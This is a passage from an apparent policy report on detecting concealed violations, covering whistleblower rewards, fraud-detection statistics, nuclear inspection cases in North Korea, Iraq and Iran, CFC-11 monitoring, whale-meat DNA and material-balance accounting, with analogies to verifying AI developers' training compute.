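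Rewards might also deter fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced payments for tips to the SEC, and Berger and Lee studied its effect using a score that estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts. The business school Chicago Booth reports that the score fell by up to 22% at companies not previously exposed to state whistleblower laws. However, a company that became better at faking its accounts would also lower its score. Berger and Lee did not assess the costs of the rewards.

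In a seven-page note, British financial regulators argued against rewarding whistleblowers. Nyreröd objects in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* that the note cited no research and contained many inaccuracies.

On balance, rewards probably bring more employees forward, but there is less evidence that they bring them forward sooner. A reward that is a percentage of the money recovered grows with the fraud, so an employee who expects one may have a reason to wait.

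### People who cheated their employers

ACFE's 2026 study draws on cases from 143 countries and territories. The association asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest fraud against an employer that they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. It counted only finished investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it. The sample therefore leans towards large, solved cases and leaves out any fraud an employer handled without an examiner. About 90% of the cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's money or property, and only 6% involved false financial statements.

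Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers sent 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, but 5% lasted more than five years.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
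|---|---|---|
| Notification by police or other law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |

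ACFE concludes that an organisation that looks for fraud can find it up to four times faster than one that waits to hear about it. The ratio comes from comparing surveillance with police notification, each of which accounts for about 2% of cases. The methods also catch different frauds. A monthly reconciliation will catch a fraud quickly if it shows up in a month's figures, and otherwise will miss it every time. The frauds that get past such checks are left for the police to find years later. This would produce much of the pattern in the table even if no method were faster than another on the same fraud.

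Employers that carried out surprise audits found frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months at employers that did not. But larger employers were more likely to carry them out (52% of those with at least 100 staff, compared with 16% of smaller ones), so other things that larger employers do may explain some of the difference. Employers that paid whistleblowers also found frauds sooner, after 8 months rather than 12, although their median losses were only 7% lower.

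Duration also varied with the type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Median duration |
|---|---|
| False financial statements | 24 months |
| Expense claims | 18 months |
| Billing | 14 months |
| Tampering with cheques and payments | 13 months |
| Payroll | 13 months |
| Corruption | 12 months |
| Theft of property other than cash | 12 months |
| Theft of cash on hand | 9 months |

False financial statements may last longer partly because companies prepare them yearly. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) suggests that an employer might not notice the problem until it reviews its quarterly reports. The fraudster's seniority also seems to matter. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Executives can overrule the people who check the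 figures, and their staff may be afraid to report them.

### Which sample resembles a false report to a regulator

A company usually wants to know if an employee is stealing from it, and its auditors and managers can help find out. But if the company gives a regulator a false figure, they may be helping to hide it.

The 216 frauds at American companies that Dyck and colleagues studied are therefore closer to a false regulatory filing than the typical case in ACFE's study is. The most relevant ACFE cases are financial statement frauds and frauds by owners and executives, which had median durations of 24 and 23 months, about double the overall figure. The median in Dyck and colleagues' study was only 14 months, even though it usually counts the time until public exposure. One reason may be that many of those frauds involved misleading announcements that events soon disproved. Together, the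 two studies suggest that a false filing that somebody eventually exposes would typically last between one and two years.

Even the shareholder cases overstate a regulator's chances of detecting underreported compute. Short sellers and analysts exposed 43 of the 152 cases, and they were watching because money depended on the company's share price. A false figure for training compute might not affect the share price, and some AI developers have no publicly traded shares. A whistleblower reward modelled on the False Claims Act would also need a new source of money, either a fine, as for ships' crews, or a separate fund. The Act pays whistleblowers from money the government recovers, but a developer that understates its compute has not necessarily taken any government money.

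## Physical traces and satellite images

Weapons material and banned chemicals leave physical evidence whether or not anyone discloses them. This evidence is more useful to an outside observer if the violator could not have avoided leaving it, if it lasts a long time, and if the observer can collect it from somewhere they are allowed to go.

Some plutonium-producing reactors contain graphite, and running them inevitably and permanently changes it. The neutrons that make plutonium also strike impurities in the graphite, such as titanium, and turn some of their atoms into heavier isotopes (versions of the same element that differ in weight). The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reports that measuring these isotopes could reveal a reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within about 2%. But inspectors need samples from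 the core, so the operator has to let them in. For a large producer, even 2% is a lot of plutonium, amounting to 1.5 tons for the nine American graphite reactors at Hanford.

Dust is easier to collect. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with a 10-by-10-centimetre cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), analysts can measure a single particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which may hold only a few trillionths of a gram of plutonium. On the IAEA's website, the head of its environmental sample laboratory compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck always remains however much you clean.

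Such sensitive tests can also detect a speck carried in on someone's glove. The agency therefore assembles its swipe kits in a clean room and keeps them under an inspector's control. It also sends laboratories blank samples, and others with known contents, without telling them which are which.

### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force only in April 1992. On 4 May, North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) recounts that officials said their separation plant had run only one campaign, in spring 1990. They said it had extracted roughly 100 grams of plutonium, which is too little for even a crude bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods.

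Inspectors swiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the freshly purified plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified.

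Suppose that N atoms of plutonium-241 are present at separation. After t years, N·e^(−λt) of them remain, where the decay rate λ is ln 2/14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. The other N(1 − e^(−λt)) have become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 gives a ratio R = e^(λt) − 1, and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + R)/λ

To illustrate with invented ratios, suppose a swipe from July 1992 holds 12 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. Then t = ln(1.12)/0.0485, or 2.34 years, so the separation took place in about March 1990. A ratio of 5 to 100 would give a date in the summer of 1991, and 16 to 100 would give the summer of 1989. A 5% error in the 12-to-100 ratio would move the date by about 40 days, so campaigns a year apart should be easy to distinguish.

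The formula is approximate because americium-241 also decays. Its half-life is 432.2 years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *United States of Americium*, so very little is lost in a few years. *High-resolution records of cesium, plutonium, americium, and uranium isotopes in sediment cores*, a study of mud from Swiss lakes, gives the full equation. Using it changes the answer in the example by less than two days, but for 50-year-old plutonium the approximate formula would be wrong by about a year.

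A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a perfect separation. Any americium left behind makes the plutonium look older than it is, and a sample that mixes dust from two campaigns gives a date somewhere between them. Measurements of plutonium with a documented history give some idea of the accuracy. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) dates a batch separated on 30 September 1970 to within 22 days, but dates another batch from the same year 184 days too early.

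The North Korean swipes pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Two other results contradicted the declaration. The plutonium in the waste and the glove boxes had a different proportion of plutonium-240 from the plutonium North Korea had handed over, although all of it was supposed to come from the same rods. The fuel also seemed to have spent longer in the reactor, or been run at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

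North Korea denied separating more plutonium. It said waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements.

The swipes could not show how much plutonium was missing. The extra material amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright estimated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but he drew on intelligence as well as inspections.

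The obvious next step was to sample the waste from the separation plant. American satellite photographs taken over many years suggested where it might be. Early pictures of a building about 150 metres from the plant showed two storeys and a pair of trenches leading towards it. In later pictures, earth covered the lower storey. When inspectors visited in September 1992, before they knew about the photographs, they saw only a one-storey building under military control and had no equipment that could find a hidden basement.

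North Korea refused when the agency asked to go back and take samples. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that it could not ignore the photographs because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. Its answer would have been much weaker if it had only had the photographs.

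Inconsistencies in North Korea's false declaration of 4 May 1992 began to emerge in July, about two months later. The delay is about three years if counted from the first undeclared campaign, but North Korea was not required to report its plutonium to inspectors until 1992. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. The formal basis was North Korea's refusal of access, and the agency still could not say whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

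North Korea soon made that harder to establish. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor much faster than the IAEA expected. Inspectors had wanted to choose rods from known positions in the core and determine whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea offered to let them sample the rods later, in the storage pond, where nobody could tell which rod had come from which position. The rods still contained the radioactive evidence, but without knowing their positions, inspectors could no longer use it to settle the question.

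### Iraq's enrichment plant

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the buildings they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1982, Iraqi physicists at the centre worked on a secret method of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs.

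Iraq used electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium. A strong magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the rest, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used this method to make the first atomic bomb, then abandoned it as inefficient. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes the failure to consider it as a major intelligence error by independent experts as well as by governments and the IAEA. No export rules covered the components. Iraq ordered the enormous iron cores for its magnets from Europe in a rough form to avoid suspicion, then machined them at home.

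American planners had already bombed the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was. They thought it might be a missile factory or house centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries use for enrichment. A few rockets from a stray attack hit the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded the building must be important and destroyed it. The plant had no visible air defences or rings of fences because the surrounding district was a military exclusion zone.

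After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and accept inspections. The first team arrived in May 1991. Iraq said Tarmiya had made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit that claim. Davis and Kay describe a 175-megawatt substation on the site and more than a hundred large transformers feeding a single building.

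While the team was in Iraq, a defector left the country and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be parts of the magnets used for electromagnetic separation. Veterans of the American wartime programme also studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya.

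The second team tried to find the equipment. On 23 June, Iraqi guards kept the team out of a military camp where inspectors could hear heavy machinery moving. When the guards let them in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors went to another camp without notice. Guards again refused them entry, but two members of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round to intercept the convoy and photographed the equipment, although Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

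Laboratory analysis supplied separate evidence. The IAEA says its laboratory handled almost 900 samples from eight inspections that year. According to the IAEA Bulletin, some contained uranium with so little uranium-235 left that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The Bulletin says this work contributed to Iraq's disclosure. Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, gives more weight to the photographs of the convoy and the threat of stronger sanctions.

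The detection is best classified as testimony, confirmed by the power supply and the photographs, because the defector seems to have been the first to name the process. Counting from 1982, the concealment lasted about nine years, though the earliest experiments may not have broken any rule. Physical evidence then led to an admission within two months, but inspectors had gained access to Tarmiya only because Iraq had lost a war.

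### Iran, from Natanz to Turquzabad

Iran's case shows how inspectors can use a tip to decide where to take swipe samples. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. When IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003, they found a centrifuge plant under construction.

Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because the arrangements Iran followed at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. But Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

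Iran denied the inspectors permission to take swipes at Kalaye until August 2003, and by then workers had extensively renovated the building. The swipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted the tests in October. If the concealment began with the unreported import of 1991, it had lasted about eleven or twelve years.

The particles did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, because a particle can show what someone did to the uranium without showing who did it or where. Iran said the most enriched particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency's later comparison with parts from Pakistan largely supported this.

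Iran kept trying to defeat this kind of detection. According to Hansen, it made extensive efforts to bury its nuclear sites, give them cover stories and clean them before inspectors could take samples.

In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of an archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse outside Tehran. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials thought made up about a fifth of the archive. The researchers saw only selected documents, which they found convincing but could not authenticate. Iran said the documents were fake.

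The documents described a budgeted plan to build five nuclear weapons. In 2015 the IAEA had concluded that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues judge that this was wrong, and that by late 2003 Iran had finished a weapon design and was preparing factories. More than a decade of inspections had not established this. Inspectors could use swipe samples to show that someone had handled uranium in a room, but not that a committee had approved five bombs.

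In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, and said it had held equipment and material from the programme. Satellite images showed that Iran had removed a large amount of material from the site in the months after Netanyahu announced the theft of the archive in April. IAEA inspectors took swipe samples there in 2019, when the site was largely empty, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Iran had never declared any nuclear material there. In 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used the site from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both.

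Without the tip, inspectors would have had no reason to choose that warehouse over any other in Tehran. The swipe samples gave the IAEA its own evidence, so it did not have to rely on Israel's word. But Netanyahu's announcement about the archive probably also warned Iran to clear the building, and inspectors found only dust when they might otherwise have found containers to count.

### Banned CFC-11

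Some physical traces can be detected far from their source. CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, banned nearly all production of the gas worldwide from 2010. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and spreads around the globe, so scientists on a remote island can detect emissions from a country that would not let them into its factories.

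Scientists can estimate the world's yearly emissions of a gas by adding the change in the total amount in the air to the amount the atmosphere destroys. In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 50,000 tonnes. A large part of that is innocent leakage from old foam in buildings and refrigerators.

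*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Changes in atmospheric circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise, but the rest was hard to explain without unreported new production.

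The global measurements gave only a rough idea of where the CFC-11 came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan that pick up pollution from the mainland. It traced spikes in CFC-11 back to their sources using models of past winds. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

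By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, and emissions from eastern China had dropped too. The publicity probably helped. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, which gave officials specific companies to look at.

The illegal production probably went on for five or six years before anyone discovered it. The extra gas was in the air within months, but scientists needed several years of data to distinguish it from gas leaking out of foam and from the effects of shifts in the weather. A smaller producer might have escaped notice. Scientists could use the air measurements to trace the gas to provinces but not to individual factories, so the authorities still had to find the producers.

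### Whale meat on sale

Whale meat on sale in shops still holds evidence of the species it came from. The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, but Japan kept catching some whales, mainly minkes, under a research exemption, and the meat was legal to sell. A trader could therefore pass off meat from a protected species as minke.

*Which Whales Are Hunted?* (1994) describes how the geneticists Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi tested whale meat from Japanese shops in 1993. Wildlife trade rules prevented them from taking the meat out of the country without a permit, so they set up a portable laboratory in a hotel room, copied stretches of the DNA and took the copies home. They compared the copies with DNA from known whales and found that some of the meat came from humpback and fin whales, which Japan's research programme was not catching at the time.

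This did not prove that anyone had broken the ban. Some of the meat might have spent years in a freezer, and Japan had legally imported fin whale from Iceland until the early 1990s. DNA identifies the species, and often the population, but it does not show when the whale died.

South Korea allowed people to sell minke whales that had drowned accidentally in fishing nets if they reported them. In a later study, Scott Baker and other researchers bought whale meat there repeatedly between 1999 and 2003 and used DNA profiles to tell whether two pieces came from the same animal. They estimated the number of whales on the market from how often the same ones turned up again. For example, if one round of shopping finds 100 whales, and 20 of the 100 in a second round are repeats, the total is about 500. Their more elaborate version of this calculation gave about 827 whales over the five years, compared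 with 458 in the official figures.

The estimate had a standard error of 164, so the true number could have been well below 827, but it was unlikely to be as low as 458. The researchers needed no access to boats or harbours, because sellers had to sell the meat where anyone could buy it. An AI model sold to the public can also be tested, although its answers are much less direct evidence of its training compute than DNA is of a species.

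### The false alarm at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for aid. Four years later, American intelligence agencies obtained satellite images of a large underground project near Kumchang-ri. The unit doing the digging had also built tunnels at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, according to Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher. Some analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the project might be a secret reactor and reprocessing plant.

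Someone leaked the suspicion to the *New York Times* before the agencies had reached a joint judgment, and the newspaper published it as an established finding. The Clinton administration ordered a review of its North Korea policy and began negotiating for access. An American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for either a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Lewis argues that the months-long delay was harmful because the administration later ran out of time to negotiate a deal on North Korea's missiles.

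The photographs had correctly shown a big excavation, but they could not show what it was for. The link to the tunnelling unit was weak evidence, since an army that digs tunnels for one purpose will probably dig them for others. Analysts had made the opposite mistake with Tarmiya, where they could see the building that enriched uranium but thought it might be a missile factory.

Satellite images can miss a site if the owner chooses an ordinary building, as Syria did for its reactor. The National Academies' study warns that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, with few guards and little traffic. Even without shielding, their radiation would be detectable only within about 100 metres.

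Images are often more useful for disproving a claim, provided it describes something a camera would have seen. While Iran was negotiating over its nuclear programme in the mid-2010s, the opposition group that had disclosed Natanz claimed that Iran had a secret enrichment plant beneath the Tehran site of a company called Matiran. It said Iran had built the underground halls between 2004 and 2008. Google Earth had seven pictures of the site from those years, and none showed unusual construction. There was also no sign of the ventilation or electrical substation that such a plant would need.

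Lewis also found a foreign engineer who had visited Matiran and confirmed that it made identity documents. The group's photograph of a radiation-proof door came from the factory of a firm that made bank vault doors. The American government said it did not believe the claim, and the story soon faded without anyone having to negotiate an inspection.

The missing substation was useful evidence because an enrichment plant cannot run without power. The same reasoning applies to a large data centre, which also has to get rid of a lot of heat. But it would not help find AI chips that were switched off and stored in a warehouse.

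## Accounts that do not add up

Comparing what went into a site with what came out and what is still there can expose concealment without a photograph or an informant. Nuclear inspectors call this a material balance. For example, a satellite cannot show what is inside a closed warehouse, but the owner usually bought the contents from somebody, and the seller may have kept records. The method works only if the concealer cannot alter all the figures being compared.

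### How much a balance can miss

Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for over a set period, usually a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books, and the last is the amount measured. According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, the result should be zero for countable items, and any other result needs investigating. For material handled in bulk, such as powders and liquids, inspectors expect a gap, because nobody can measure it exactly and some of it gets stuck in the equipment.

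Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium. It receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 104 kg at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 800 − 790 − 104 = 6 kg.

Whether 6 kg matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 kg on each of the two stock measurements and 0.7% on receipts (about 5.6 kg) and shipments (about 5.5 kg). If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1² + 5.6² + 5.5² + 1²), or about 8 kg. Measurement error alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 6 kg. But 6 kg is also three-quarters of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA assumes may be enough for a bomb.

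The inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they can tolerate a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is taken, they should set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 13 kg. Someone who took 8 kg during the year would set off that alarm only about a quarter of the time. A theft would have to reach 3.29 standard deviations, or about 26 kg, for the inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

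A larger plant with the same percentage error can lose far more plutonium. The table uses an overall error of 1% of the plutonium handled, as in the example.

| Plutonium handled per year | Typical error | Alarm threshold | Theft that inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing | The same, in units of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 1.3 kg | 2.6 kg | 0.3 |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 13 kg | 26 kg | 3.3 |
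| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

At this level of accuracy, inspectors relying on the yearly balance alone can expect to notice an 8 kg loss only at plants that handle less than about 240 kg a year.

Weighing more batches does not necessarily help. If a plant measures 800 kg in 100 batches, and each measurement has its own random 1% error, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about 0.8 kg. But if the scale reads 1% low on every batch, the total is off by 8 kg. This second kind of error grows in proportion to the amount of material the plant handles.

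Large gaps occur in practice. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a 206 kg plutonium shortfall at its Tokai reprocessing plant after about 25 years of operation, equal to about 3% of the plutonium involved. Officials attributed part of the shortfall to plutonium that had left with the waste and part to radioactive decay into americium. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but accounts with a gap that large could not have ruled out theft.

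The IAEA has goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect and how quickly. The amount is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The usual limit is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still in used fuel.

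According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the quantity goal concerns whether a significant quantity has gone missing over the whole balance period, and the timeliness goal concerns an abrupt diversion within it. In the 800 kg plant, a monthly balance would have an error of only about 1.6 kg, because less plutonium passes through in a month, so inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a sudden theft of about 5 kg. But someone who took 8 kg in twelve equal monthly portions would remove only about 0.7 kg each time, which is less than the monthly error. Monthly balances also give inspectors twelve chances a year to raise a false alarm, so there would be close to a 50% chance of at least one even if no plutonium were missing. Someone would also have to measure all the plutonium in the pipes every month.

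Even accounts that balance perfectly cover only the material recorded in them. Iraq's secret enrichment programme used uranium that Iraq had never reported, so checking the accounts of its declared uranium would not have revealed the programme.

### Iraq's growth medium

The Security Council's orders to Iraq after the Gulf War also covered biological weapons, which a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy. Iraq said it had none and admitted only to a military research programme that had employed ten people and produced ten papers.

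UNSCOM (1996) described its general method as comparing what Iraq had imported or produced with what it had used or destroyed. In biology, the most revealing import was growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections.

In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi procurement body had imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988 alone. Iraq's figures showed that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, while hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils quickly once opened. The order did not include the types that hospitals use most, but the types Iraq bought were suitable for growing anthrax and the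 bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes to explain. At 200 kg a year, the hospitals would have used only 1.4 tonnes of the shipment from 1988 to 1994. The remaining gap of more than 15 tonnes was far too large to be a measurement error. It was much easier to detect than 8 kg of plutonium missing from a plant that handles tonnes of it, because legitimate use of the medium was so small.

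Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, where it might have survived. Iraq produced documents to support this account, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The inspectors had other evidence. Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam was for making animal feed, but the design included expensive air filters of the kind used to contain dangerous organisms. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter it bought for the plant, stating that it would go to a different site.

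The imports were six years old before inspectors paid them much attention. The British Iraq Inquiry reports that UNSCOM did not try to draw up a balance of Iraq's equipment and growth medium until autumn 1994. According to *New Era Threat*, there were only three dedicated biological inspections in the first four years after the war, and Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological work, said that nobody there had been pushing the issue.

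The inspectors also needed sales records that Iraq could not alter. The news agency JTA, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the inspectors wrote to several governments in December 1994 to ask about sales of biological materials. Israel gave them documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium in the 1980s.

What followed in 1995 is easiest to judge from the order of events, most of which comes from UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

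| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | UNSCOM confronts Iraq with its findings |
| April | UNSCOM tells the Security Council there is a high risk that Iraq used the imports to make biological weapons |
| 1 July | Iraq admits that it had an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq submits a written declaration that repeats the denial |
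| 7 August | Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | An Iraqi minister directs the inspectors to a farm, where they find more than half a million pages of documents |
| 22 August | UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, interviews Kamel in Amman |

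Iraq admitted to having an offensive programme five weeks before Kamel defected, and evidence against Iraq was already public by then. In February, Wright (1995) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* Ekeus's disclosure that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than it could have needed for medicine. Yet accounts of the case often give Kamel most of the credit. The Washington Institute, for instance, attributes much of what became known about Iraq's remaining capabilities to the revelations that followed his defection.

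Ekeus said in Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* that inspections and the comparison of imports with civilian needs had broken the secrecy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support his account, as does Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the Iraqi programme. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Hindawi had orders to describe Al Hakam as a peaceful plant, and later said that "the inspectors were not fooled".

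Iraq made the July admission partly because the missing growth medium had made its denials hard to believe, and partly because it was under severe economic sanctions and wanted the Security Council to lift them. In May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had said Iraq would address the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

Kamel deserves much more credit for the August disclosures, but mainly because he defected, not because of what he told the inspectors. Iraq disclosed the bombs and warheads five days before Ekeus interviewed him, apparently because it expected him to reveal them anyway. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the record of the interview, Ekeus asks whether there were 25 biological warheads and Kamel simply agrees. Without the defection, Iraq might have kept claiming that it had made the agents but never put them into weapons.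 UNSCOM conceded in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors until the defection.

The case belongs under accounts that do not add up. Inspectors uncovered the programme, with important leads from Israeli intelligence. Iraq was required to declare it from April 1991, so the concealment lasted about three and a half years if the autumn 1994 review counts as the first revelation. Iraq partially confirmed the programme after four and a quarter years.

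Confronting a concealer with a gap in its accounts also shows it what it needs to explain. When Iraq drafted a new declaration in July 1995, UNSCOM strongly suspected that it had adjusted its agent production figures to account for the missing growth medium. Iraq had similarly claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed only 83, to hide that it was making its own missile engines.

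The missile accounts eventually came close to balancing anyway. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from a single supplier, which gave the inspectors the engines' serial numbers. The inspectors dug up the remains of destroyed missiles and checked Iraq's records of those it had fired. By November 1997, according to UNSCOM, they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817. Missiles can be counted, as AI chips can, but accounting for the imports could not establish how many missiles Iraq had built itself, and the inspectors still could not verify what had happened to seven of those.

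The inspectors never managed a similar balance for biological weapons. In December 1995 UNSCOM (1995) said that a balance was impossible without definite figures from Iraq for the agents and munitions it had produced, filled and destroyed. Inspectors could tell from the growth medium that Iraq was lying, but not how much anthrax it had made.

### Tuna sales and Chinese catches

Fishing boats are hard to watch at sea, but most of the catch has to pass through a market. An international commission sets each country's quota for southern bluefin tuna, most of which goes to Japan. In 2006 the commission received an independent review, which found that much more of this tuna had been sold in Japan than the reported catch could explain. The head of Australia's fisheries authority put the excess at 178,000 tonnes over about twenty years, and the commission cut Japan's quota from about 6,000 tonnes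 to 3,000.

A year's tuna sales are hard to compare with that year's catch because traders can keep frozen tuna for a long time. The sales figures may also count resold fish twice and miss private sales. Japan disputed the size of the excess, and the commission kept the review confidential, so outsiders could not check its assumptions. But storage only moves fish from one year to another, so it cannot explain an excess that persists for decades.

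If the overfishing began in the mid-1980s, it went on for about twenty years before anyone officially established it. People could have found the discrepancy by comparing sales with catches, so the delay suggests that nobody with the authority to act had made the comparison properly.

Chinese catch figures were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2001 the fisheries scientists Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly built a statistical model that predicted the catch in each part of the ocean from conditions such as depth and plankton growth. The predictions matched reported catches reasonably well in most places. But China had reported about 10.1 million tonnes for 1999, and the model predicted only 5.5 million. Watson and Pauly suggested that local officials had exaggerated because the state rewarded them for increasing production. World catches had seemed to be growing, but after correcting for China,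 Watson and Pauly found that they had been falling since the late 1980s.

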